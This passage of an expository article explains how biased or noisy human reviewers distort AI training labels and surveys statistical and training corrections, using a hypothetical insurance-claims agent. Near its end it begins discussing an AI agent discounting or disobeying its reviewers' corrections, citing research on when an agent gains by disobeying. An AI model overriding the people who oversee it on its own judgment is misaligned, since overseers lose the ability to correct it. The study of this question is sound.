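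chance that the answer is k ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × …

Here π(k) is the overall share of claims with answer k, and each θ(k) is the chance, from one reviewer's table, that the reviewer would make the decision they made if k were true. The second step uses those estimates to recalculate π and the tables. A reviewer's chance of deciding j when the answer is k becomes

expected number of claims with answer k on which the reviewer decided j / expected number of claims with answer k

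Suppose A, B and a third reviewer, C, each review the same 100 claims. The method starts by assuming that half the claims deserve payment and that every reviewer is right 80% of the time. If A and C would pay a claim and B would refuse it, the chance that it deserves payment is

(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 80%

The same calculation for each pattern of decisions gives the following results.

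| Claims | A | B | C | Chance that each deserves payment | Expected number that deserve payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pay | Pay | Pay | 98.5% | 39.4 |
| 20 | Pay | Refuse | Pay | 80% | 16.0 |
| 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | 20% | 2.0 |
| 30 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1.5% | 0.5 |

About 58 claims are expected to deserve payment. B refused about 18.5 of these, so B's estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 18.5 / 58, or 32%. B's new table is:

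| True answer | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 68% | 32% |
| Refuse | 1% | 99% |

The same step estimates that A wrongly refuses only 4% of valid claims and C 1%. The method then reassesses the 20 claims that only B refused. It now gives B's refusals less weight, so the estimated chance that each claim deserves payment rises from 80% to 93%. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

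This is more informative than a majority vote. After the update, B's approval is strong evidence that a claim is valid, but B's refusal is only weak evidence that it is invalid. The method could use both facts when the reviewers disagree about a claim.

### When most reviewers make the same mistake

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid and Skene's method assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. A shared prejudice breaks this assumption. Suppose reviewers B and C distrust small clinics and reviewer A doesn't. Of 100 small-clinic claims, all three would pay 50 and all three would refuse 20. A would correctly pay the other 30, but B and C would refuse them.

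From the same starting point, the method gives each disputed claim a 20% chance of deserving payment. It then estimates that A pays 56% of the claims the insurer should refuse, while B and C refuse 98% of them. On the next pass, the estimated chance that a disputed claim deserves payment falls to 3%. The method has rated the only fair reviewer as careless and given the wrong answer a higher probability. A fourth reviewer who shared B and C's prejudice would make the result worse.

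The starting tables build in this trust in the majority. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) began with tables in which reviewers are nearly always right, and this fitted new data better than the best of 30 random starts. Starting this way also keeps the method from swapping "pay" and "refuse" throughout. If it started with tables in which reviewers are nearly always wrong, it could make that swap and fit the decisions equally well.

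Tests on AI judges show how much shared errors can matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

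independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Their majority verdict was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

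All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. These judges were AI models, and Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the same calculation applies to any group whose members tend to make the same mistakes.

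More reviewers can even lower accuracy. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. People tend to miss things that are rare. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those cells on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

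p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 40%, this comes to 35%, and with seven reviewers it falls to 29%. An insurer could therefore make worse decisions by sending difficult small-clinic claims to a larger panel, if most of the panel would refuse a valid claim.

Disagreement between reviewers isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a strict reviewer and a lenient one should score the same comment differently. The paper argues that it is more useful for each reviewer to apply their own standard consistently than for reviewers to agree, because an adjustment for strictness can then make their scores comparable.

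### Testing whether reviewers are consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests of consistency. A reviewer can judge the same case at two times, two versions of a case that differ only in wording, the same options in a different order, or several cases that raise the same underlying issue. A large change in the answer suggests that the reviewer had no settled view or was responding to something irrelevant.

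The wording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be, on a scale up to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In 281 comparisons of one person's scores for two equivalent requests, 71% of the pairs of scores differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. The comparisons covered only three pairs of requests, which a single researcher had judged equivalent.

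To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for each rater. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent raters changed 18.6% of the majority labels in this analysis, as reported earlier.

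The paper's appendix reports 17 reversals when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine both counts. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed fewer labels than that figure suggests.

The ratio can also penalise good judgement. Requests about self-harm range from a question about warning signs to a demand for methods. A rater who distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who marks the whole theme as dangerous. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm. If so, removing the others would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate. The study does establish that selecting the "consistent" raters produces stricter labels. It also found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency, so a company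 could not screen for it when hiring.

### Why a consistent reviewer can still be biased

Suppose one reviewer refuses every small-clinic claim. Given the same claims a month later, this reviewer will make the same decision every time and have perfect consistency. Another reviewer is fair but finds the claims difficult, and is right 90% of the time on each attempt. If the two attempts are independent, this reviewer makes the same decision twice with probability

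0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

A company that removed reviewers with less than 85% consistency would lose the fair reviewer and keep the prejudiced one. Its training data would then be more consistent but also more biased.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Consistency tests are good at finding random error, and they can show that a reviewer responds to irrelevant wording.

Comparing reviews of two versions of a case can also help detect prejudice if the difference between them is chosen to test for it. For example, an insurer could prepare two versions of a claim that differ only in the size of the clinic, then randomly give each reviewer one version. If reviewers refused the small-clinic version more often, clinic size would be affecting their decisions. With enough such pairs, the insurer could estimate the effect for each reviewer.

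### Departures from the group's own criteria

Many reviewers score a case on several criteria before giving an overall verdict, which lets researchers check whether the verdict fits the reviewer's own scores. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

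Kitch and Shah used all the reviews to learn how reviewers as a group turn criterion scores into an overall rating. Their model assumed only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the rating, and it fitted the data better than a simple weighted sum. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 1.2 points when the other scores were high, but by only 0.4 when they were low. Assuming fixed weights could therefore make this common way of judging look like a personal quirk.

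For each review, the departure from the group is

|f(x) − y|

where x is the reviewer's criterion scores, f(x) is the overall rating that the group's rule would give for those scores, and y is the rating that the reviewer gave. Kitch and Shah call this *commensuration bias*, although it would count as reviewer bias in the sense used here only if it were systematic and made decisions worse. The median departure was about 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews departed by more than 3.

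They then simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. When they replaced each reviewer's rating with the one implied by the group's rule, 16% of the decisions changed. Real decisions also involve senior reviewers, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect at a real conference.

Rounding explains some of the departure. Reviewers could give only even numbers, while the group's rule can produce any number, so a reviewer whose scores imply a 5 has to depart from the rule by at least one point. If implied ratings were spread evenly, rounding alone would produce an average departure of half a point, compared with the 0.9 that Kitch and Shah found. Rounding would probably account for some of the changed decisions too.

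A reviewer may also have a good reason to disagree with the others, such as a problem that none of the criteria covers. This seems to have happened when micro1 tested changes to its interviewing agent before release. Reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but most of the nine fault scores barely changed. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the reviewers noticed something the checklist had missed. Correcting their impressions to match the checklist would have removed the evidence of it.

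To look for bias, a company would need to keep the direction of each departure, which the absolute value discards. Suppose the insurer's reviewers scored each claim for medical need, price and paperwork before making a decision. If reviewer B gave small and large clinics the same scores but refused small clinics more often, B's departures would all point the same way. But if prejudice led B to mark down small clinics' paperwork and then refuse their claims, the decisions would fit the scores and the departures would be close to zero. If the whole group shared a prejudice, it would be part of the group's rule, and a fair reviewer would depart from that rule.

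### Reviewing the same case again

In a blind re-review, someone judges a case without seeing the earlier decision. Comparing the two decisions reveals different things depending on who does the second review and under what conditions.

| Who judges the case again | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same reviewer, soon afterwards | Random error or the lack of a settled view |
| The same reviewer, when rested | An effect of fatigue or strain, as the rater-state hypothesis predicts |
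| The same reviewer, months later | A change in the reviewer's standards |
| Another reviewer | A difference in severity or in how they read the policy |
| Specialists with ample time | Errors that reviewers make under normal conditions |

For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of a reviewer's cases should be hidden repeats, with at least 20 other cases in between so that the reviewer doesn't remember their earlier answer. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats for each reviewer, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random but not to rank careful reviewers. With 20 repeats, a reviewer whose true consistency is 82% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 99%.

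Reviewing old cases again can also help detect drift shared by all reviewers, which overlapping reviews cannot detect. Micro1 could mix some recordings from March into the August batch without telling the reviewers. If the same recordings scored higher in August, that would suggest that standards had relaxed. The firm would need enough recordings to rule out chance, and reviewers might recognise an old version of the agent and judge it differently.

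Hiding the earlier decision from reviewers guards against confirmation bias. A company can also measure the agent's influence by having reviewers decide before and after they see its decision. If they approve a claim at first but refuse it after seeing that the agent refused it, the agent's decision has influenced them.

### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases come closest to showing whether reviewers are right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends adding made-up failures, known bad outputs and replays of past near misses to the cases that reviewers check. The company knows the right answer to a made-up failure because it created the mistake. For a past case, it can ask people to examine it with enough time and resources, then compare their answer with reviewers' decisions under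 a normal workload.

Reviewers A and B catch errors equally often, so the insurer would have to plant correct decisions as well as errors. If it planted 50 correct decisions on small-clinic claims, A should overturn about one and B about 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Planted errors can also reveal blind spots that a whole group shares. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses them to test panels of AI judges, and the same calculation works for people. It compares how often all the judges miss an error with how often they would if their mistakes were independent:

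lift = share of planted errors that everyone misses / product of the individual miss rates

If three reviewers each miss 20% of planted errors and their mistakes are independent, all three should miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If all three miss the same 8% of errors, that is 10 times the expected rate, or a lift of 10. The reviewers might share an assumption, or those errors might be harder to spot. Either way, unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. But the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and people who share the reviewers' assumptions may not think of the most important ones.

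The company also has to keep planted cases out of its ordinary records. If it adds 50 planted errors to 1,000 real claims and reviewer A catches 40 of them, A's override rate rises from 9.8% to 13.1%. A promotion rule that used this figure would penalise the agent for errors the company planted. The company must also ensure that a planted error never reaches a customer, even if a reviewer approves it.

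Reviewers may treat planted cases differently if they can recognise them. An invented claim might have unusually tidy paperwork, an implausible name or an error more obvious than any the agent makes. A reviewer who realises the claim is planted may take extra care but go back to approving real claims quickly, so the test will overstate how well they normally work. Reviewers have more reason to look for planted cases if they know the results affect their pay or ranking. The company can check whether reviewers spend longer on planted cases than on similar real ones.

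Planted cases can also change how reviewers treat the real ones. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests. The app mixed unlabelled images with images whose correct labels were already known, and used the known ones to give feedback and rank participants. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, while the researchers set the share among the known images at either 20% or 50%.

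Participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when the feedback included a higher share of them. Seeing more of these cells had evidently made participants more willing to report them. In an earlier experiment, a higher share of cancerous cells also led people to raise more false alarms. Planting many errors at the insurer could similarly make reviewers quicker to override, which might help a reviewer who approves too much but make B worse. The effect might be smaller if reviewers got no feedback on the planted cases, but the experiment did not test this.

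A company can avoid both problems by sending a random sample of real cases to specialists for a slow, blind re-review. Because the company draws the sample after reviewers have decided the cases, reviewers can't treat the sampled cases differently. However, if the agent is wrong on only 2% of claims, a sample of 500 will contain about ten errors, too few to measure accurately what share of them a reviewer catches. It will also contain about 490 correct decisions, enough to show whether a reviewer overturns too many of them.

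## How can training allow for biased corrections?

If the hypothetical insurer discarded all 350 of reviewer B's small-clinic overrides, it would remove 270 mistakes from its training data but lose 80 valid corrections. Several methods can keep more of the valid ones. The simplest require only the edits. Others require a record of who made each decision, or require specialists to establish the right answer for a sample of cases.

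### Filtering and sorting edits

At Airbnb, an AI system writes short notes while customer-support workers handle a case, and the workers can edit them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe two uses for these edits. An edited note goes straight back into the prompt for the same case, so the worker's version persists. The system is also retrained on the edits, but only on those that pass a filter, because retraining affects every later case.

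Airbnb first has a language model judge whether each edited note is correct and complete, and people check a sample. A more powerful model rewrites the notes that fail. The language model and human reviewers then compare the versions before and after the edit, and Airbnb trains only on pairs that show a clear improvement. This removes edits that reflect one worker's taste or the needs of a single case.

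Training on 8,000 examples raised the system's overall score on 1,200 conversations from 0.879 to 0.885, a small improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from more complete notes. But Wu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on unfiltered edits, so the result shows that training on filtered edits helped but not whether the filtering itself contributed. Language models also selected the training pairs and scored the results, so a quirk in their judgement could have influenced both.

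A filter helps less if it shares the reviewer's bias. Suppose the insurer's filter keeps 90% of B's valid corrections and 20% of the mistaken overrides. That leaves 72 valid corrections and 54 mistaken overrides, so the valid share rises from 23% to 57%. If the filter is also biased against small clinics and keeps 60% of the mistaken overrides, the valid share rises only to 31%. Similarly, training only on decisions that experts consistently agree on helps less if the experts share a bias. A filter on edits also can't find the 20 errors that B approved.

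Filters can also reject good corrections for lack of evidence. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies results from clinical-trial papers into a table with 133 columns. One version dropped values that a checking model couldn't reproduce from the cited page, and 53% of the dropped values were correct. The final version marks such values for human review instead. An insurer's filter could likewise reject a correct override because it was based on a phone call that isn't in the file.

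EviSearch also separates two kinds of correction. If the system misread one paper, the reviewer corrects that entry. If it used the wrong meaning for a column, the correction becomes an edit to a written note that the system uses for later papers. Each note includes its scope and exceptions. The log records who changed the note and why, and which version was in use when the system produced each value.

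Three rounds of revising the column definitions raised accuracy from 89.91% to 91.04%, and adding these notes then raised it to 91.70%. One of the researchers played the table's owner in those rounds, and a language model scored the results. The experiment did not test what happens when a reviewer's rule is wrong.

For the insurer, this kind of sorting would limit a one-off mistake to one claim, but a mistaken rule could affect every claim. Reviewer B might propose interpreting the policy to require extra proof from small clinics. The company could read that rule, see who proposed it and delete it, whereas the same prejudice would be much harder to find in a retrained model.

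### Weights and bias terms for reviewers

The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that it makes no difference who does the judging, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. One way to relax this assumption is to give each reviewer a weight for consistency. In a version described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), the chance that reviewer k prefers output 1 to output 2 is

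σ(γₖ × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' scores, γₖ is the reviewer's weight, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic curve from the original model. If the scores differ by 1.4, a reviewer with a weight of 1 picks the better output 80% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.25 only 59% of the time. Training learns the weights along with the scores, and relies less on the second reviewer's choices.

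This helps with careless reviewers but not with prejudiced ones, who may be very consistent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of evaluators who favour men when comparing a man with a woman for a job. Such an evaluator might judge two men, or two women, well, so a single weight would have to average over both kinds of comparison. Dawid and Skene's error tables at least distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful payments.

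BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, gives each reviewer a bias term with a direction:

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ × (g₁ − g₂))

Here g is 1 if an output has a chosen attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is how strongly reviewer k favours that attribute. The term is zero when both outputs have the attribute or both lack it. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an agent on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

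The bias term changes how much the agent learns from each choice. Suppose the attribute is refusing a small clinic, and B's bias towards it is 2. Before the agent has learned to favour either decision, an ordinary comparison has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if B chooses refusal, because the bias already explains most of that choice, and rises to 0.88 if B chooses payment despite the bias. B's choice to pay therefore counts about seven times as much as a choice to refuse.

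Ferrara and colleagues tested this on AI answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated reviewers had known biases towards some of the names. Starting from a balanced agent, ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name to 0.96. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. They also used real judgements from 227 people. Training on these judgements with ordinary DPO made the answers longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the added length with no loss in judged quality. It is less clear how much should be removed in this case, since some longer answers may have been better.

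The developer has to name the attribute in advance, as with the penalty for agreeing with users' false beliefs. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of two planted attributes, the method removed only part of the bias tied to that attribute and left the other bias in the agent. An insurer that looked only for bias against small clinics could therefore miss a bias against clinics whose staff write in poor English.

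The average bias is harder to estimate, because only the differences between reviewers' biases can be estimated from their choices. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training. If the agent was treating small clinics fairly, this default protects them from B's prejudice. But if the agent was wrongly paying a third of their claims and B was right to refuse those claims, the method would treat much of B's valid correction as bias. The developer can set a different target rate, but can't get it from the reviewers' choices.

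If the software uses a separate bias term for each of 60 reviewers, the reviewers' average bias changes 60 times more slowly in training than it would as a single shared number, because each term is adjusted using only that reviewer's choices. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use one shared number plus a term for each reviewer's difference from it.

If the log doesn't include the reviewers' identities, the developer can still fit one bias term for all of them. Inferring hidden types of reviewer from their choices is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers are not enough for this, and that reviewers would have to rank at least three. A fixed term for each reviewer would miss a temporary change in the whole team, such as the effects of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

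### Corrections for random label errors

Another group of methods assumes that some labels are wrong without asking who made them. Suppose careful reviewers prefer payment with probability p, and random slips reverse a share ε of all the labels. The share of labels that favour payment is then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

which can be rewritten as

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If ε is below one half, q and p are always on the same side of 50%, which is why the misclicks in the earlier example didn't change the ranking. A developer who knows ε can recover the original preference:

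p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In that example, the formula turns the observed 62% back into 70%. It fails when ε is 50%, because the labels then contain no information.

A directional bias can change the ranking. Suppose biased reviewers turn 40% of the choices for payment into refusals and never do the reverse. A 70% preference for payment becomes 42%, so refusal now ranks higher. The bias has changed 28% of all the labels. A developer who knew this figure but thought the errors were random would calculate

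(0.42 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.56) = 32%

This is further from the truth than the uncorrected 42%. The formula moves every preference away from 50%, so it increases the error when a bias has pushed a preference to the wrong side.

Some methods allow for *asymmetric* errors, but these do not necessarily include a reviewer's bias towards one kind of answer. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), the label records whether the first or the second answer won, and errors may favour one position. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, such errors are equivalent to symmetric ones, because swapping the two answers also swaps the label. This result would cover a reviewer who too often clicks the answer on the left, but not one who prefers refusals wherever they appear on the screen.

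Even for random errors, knowing the overall error rate helps only partly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares agents trained on deliberately reversed labels with an agent trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A 50% win rate would mean the two agents being compared were equally good.

| Training method | Average win rate across the error rates tested |
|---|---|
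| Ordinary DPO | 40.7% |
| cDPO, which softens every label by the known error rate | 36.8% |
| rDPO, which corrects the loss for the known error rate | 45.3% |

The paper's method weights each pair separately and won 53–55% of comparisons, even with 30% of labels reversed. It mainly corrected the reversed pairs, while a competing method spread its corrections evenly across correct and incorrect labels.

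*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and estimates the chance that each label is wrong. It ignores a label with a 50% chance of being wrong, and can train on the opposite of one that is probably wrong. This could correct some mistaken overrides. But if the method misjudged one of B's valid corrections, it could train the agent to repeat the error B had fixed.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for labels that don't fit those of similar answers. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. In their version, SelectiveRM, the cost of matching a labelled answer to a reward model's prediction is

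distance between the answers' meanings + disagreement between the label and the predicted score

SelectiveRM matches only part of the data and leaves out the worst matches. For example, a low rating surrounded by high ratings of similar answers would match poorly, so training would probably ignore it. In tests with 20% of the labels reversed, SelectiveRM had lower squared error than ordinary training and 15 other methods on all three datasets. On the safety dataset, it reduced the error from 0.089 to 0.057.

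Pan and colleagues also estimate how noisy public datasets are. For three that contain human judgements, the estimates are 4% (HelpSteer), 39% (HH-RLHF) and 48% (SHP). These figures are the shares of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. A flagged label might be a human mistake, but it might also be a close call, a minority opinion or a case that the model predicted wrongly. A model that guessed at random would disagree with about half of the labels, so 48% could reflect a weak model as easily as careless reviewers.

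The distinction matters because SelectiveRM uses the estimate to decide how much data to leave out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perform poorly when errors resemble the systematic patterns of correct labels. Reviewer bias produces errors of this kind. In the earlier example where every small-clinic claim deserved payment, 288 of the 448 preference pairs wrongly favoured refusal and 160 correctly favoured payment. A method that selects for consistency could keep the 288 wrong pairs and drop the 160 correct ones.

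### Auditing a sample against trusted labels

*Prediction-powered correction* combines a small number of trusted labels with a large number of cheap ones, which here are the reviewers' decisions. Its simplest form is

corrected average = average of all cheap labels + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the audit

Suppose the insurer picks 100 of B's 350 small-clinic overrides at random, and specialists find that 23 were right. The cheap label says that the agent was wrong every time, or 100%. The average difference in the audit is −77 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 23%, or about 80 valid corrections among the 350. The 95% range is roughly 52 to 109. (Allowing for the large share of overrides audited would narrow it to about 56 to 105.)

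B approved the agent's decisions on the other 650 small-clinic claims. The company also needs to audit those approvals, because auditing overrides can't reveal errors that B missed.

| B's decision | Claims | Audited | Agent's errors in the audit | Estimated errors in all the claims | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 350 | 100 | 23 | About 80 | 52 to 109 |
| Approval | 650 | 100 | 3 | About 20 | 4 to 55 |

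Together, the audits suggest that the agent was wrong on about 10% of the 1,000 claims, rather than the 35% that B's overrides imply. The estimate for approvals is very uncertain because that audit found only three errors. For a tired reviewer who approved many more errors, auditing the approvals would change the overall estimate more.

The insurer could then train on B's other 250 overrides as if each had a 23% chance of being right. This would stop B's mistaken refusals from dominating, but it would treat valid and mistaken overrides alike, so the agent would learn little from them about which small-clinic claims to refuse.

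Prediction-powered training can use the details of each case. It minimises

T + λ(R_rest − R_audit)

where T is the model's average loss on the audited cases with trusted labels, R_audit is its loss on the same cases with the reviewers' labels, and R_rest is its loss on the unaudited cases with the reviewers' labels. If the audit is random, the two R terms are equal on average. The expression in brackets therefore doesn't change what the model is aiming for, but it can reduce the effect of chance in a small audit. If the insurer audits overrides and approvals at different rates, it also has to weight them, as in the audit of blocked payments.

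The number of trusted labels limits how precise this correction can be. If B made 3,500 small-clinic overrides instead of 350 and the insurer still audited only 100, the estimated valid share would be 23%, give or take about 8 points. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for training. With n trusted labels, the variance of an unbiased correction can't fall below S/n, where S is the variation that the cheap labels can't account for. Adding more cheap labels doesn't lower this limit.

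ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less random variation. If d is the size of the error that the cheap labels introduce into each training step, the best strength for the correction, when cheap labels are plentiful, is

a = d² / (d² + S/n)

A strength of 1 removes the bias completely, and a strength of 0 ignores the audit. Suppose S is 1 and there are 100 trusted labels. If d is 0.3, the strength is 0.9. If d is 0.03, the strength is only 0.08, because fully correcting such a small bias would add random error larger than the bias itself. The software estimates these quantities and adjusts the strength during training.

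Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, using a public set of human preferences. They kept the original labels for a small share of the data, which served as trusted labels, and reversed some of the rest. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the others reversed, the model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

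These reversals were random, so they didn't test a directional bias. A second experiment took its cheap labels from other reward models. The researchers report that these models disagreed with people mostly on things like length and formatting. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer when 5% of the labels were trusted.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
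|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels did worse than using only the trusted ones when the cheap labels were poor. ABC-Align did best throughout. In the last row, it raised accuracy from 66% to 71% using labels from an untrained scorer, which is surprising because those labels contain no information about people's preferences. Vague labels may have kept the model from fitting the small trusted set too closely, but Frankel and colleagues don't explain the gain.

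ABC-Align can also train agents directly. Using DPO with 5% trusted labels, it reached 72% accuracy on unseen preferences, compared with 68% for an agent trained on six times as many trusted labels and no cheap ones. It also did best in reinforcement learning on school maths problems. All the cheap labels in these experiments came from AI models or artificial reversals, so the method still needs testing on human reviewers' overrides.

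An insurer might also object to the bias that ABC-Align leaves in by design. The method minimises the average error over all cases, so if small clinics account for only a small share of claims, it could leave much of the prejudice against them in place. If the law or the contract requires equal treatment, the insurer may prefer the less precise, unbiased correction, or audit enough small-clinic claims to correct them separately.

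### Adding contrasting examples

Instead of correcting labels, a developer can add examples that contradict the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this on reward models after searching 2,500 of the models' training examples for the source of their biases. When only one of two answers was organised as a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could therefore predict people's choices more accurately by rewarding those features.

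But people may have chosen those answers for other reasons. The study compared answers that differed mainly in one exaggerated feature. People slightly tended to choose the answer with less of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12 across five features), while a reward model tended to score the answer with more of it higher (+0.36).

To reduce the biases, researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. For example, if people had preferred a plain answer about exercise to a less useful one, GPT-4o added jargon to the less useful answer, and the plain answer remained the preferred one. Further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones gave the reward models less evidence that jargon was a sign of quality.

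The models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the new pairs overcorrected. These comparisons also use the human majority as the standard, so they are unsuitable for finding a bias that most people share.

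The insurer could add pairs in which payment is the preferred decision, using small-clinic claims that specialists have confirmed are valid. In the log with 288 pairs for refusal and 160 for payment, adding 128 of these pairs would make the two sides equal. That would still be too few if every claim deserved payment. But if the insurer added only valid claims, the agent might learn to pay small clinics regardless of the evidence. The insurer would also need examples of small-clinic claims that the agent should refuse, and a separate set of claims to test for overcorrection.

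### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Biases it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering edits | Versions before and after each edit, and a checker | Any that the checker shares, and errors that reviewers approved | Checking edits and losing some valid ones |
| Sorting corrections into rules and single cases | The reason for each correction | A mistaken rule that nobody challenges | Maintaining the rules |
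| Reviewer weights | Reviewers' identities and overlapping cases | Consistent prejudice | Low |
| Reviewer bias terms | A named attribute, and identities to tell reviewers apart | Unnamed attributes, and the average bias unless the chosen target rate is right | Low in computing, but needs a decision about the target rate |
| Corrections for random errors | Many labels, and an estimated error rate for some methods | Directional bias | Low to moderate in computing |
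| Trusted labels | Random audits of overrides and approvals | Any that the specialists share, and problems in small groups that the audit barely covers | Specialists' time |
| Contrasting examples | A named feature and pairs with a known preference | Features that nobody thought to include | Writing and checking the pairs |

An audit can test the assumptions behind the methods that take less work. If 23 of 100 audited overrides were valid, reviewer B would be making many mistaken refusals, and a bias term or contrasting examples could help. If 95 were valid, the agent would be the main problem, and the same bias term could make the agent ignore the reviewer who had found its errors. An audit can also supply the target rate that the bias term needs. An insurer with time to check 200 small-clinic claims should do so before choosing how to correct the rest.

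## What is lost if an AI system discounts its reviewers' corrections?

Any method that reduces the influence of biased overrides can also reduce the influence of correct ones. Reviewer B's high override rate in the hypothetical insurer's log could mean either that B is biased or that the agent is faulty. If the agent is faulty but the company labels B biased, the company will train the agent to ignore B's corrections. The agent will then keep making the same errors. B's continued overrides will look like further proof of bias, and B may eventually stop objecting.

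An agent that always obeyed B would avoid this danger, but if B were prejudiced, it would carry out B's mistakes.

### When an agent gains by disobeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who repeatedly gives orders to an agent. Both want the same result, but only the person knows what it is. The value of an action is

value = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

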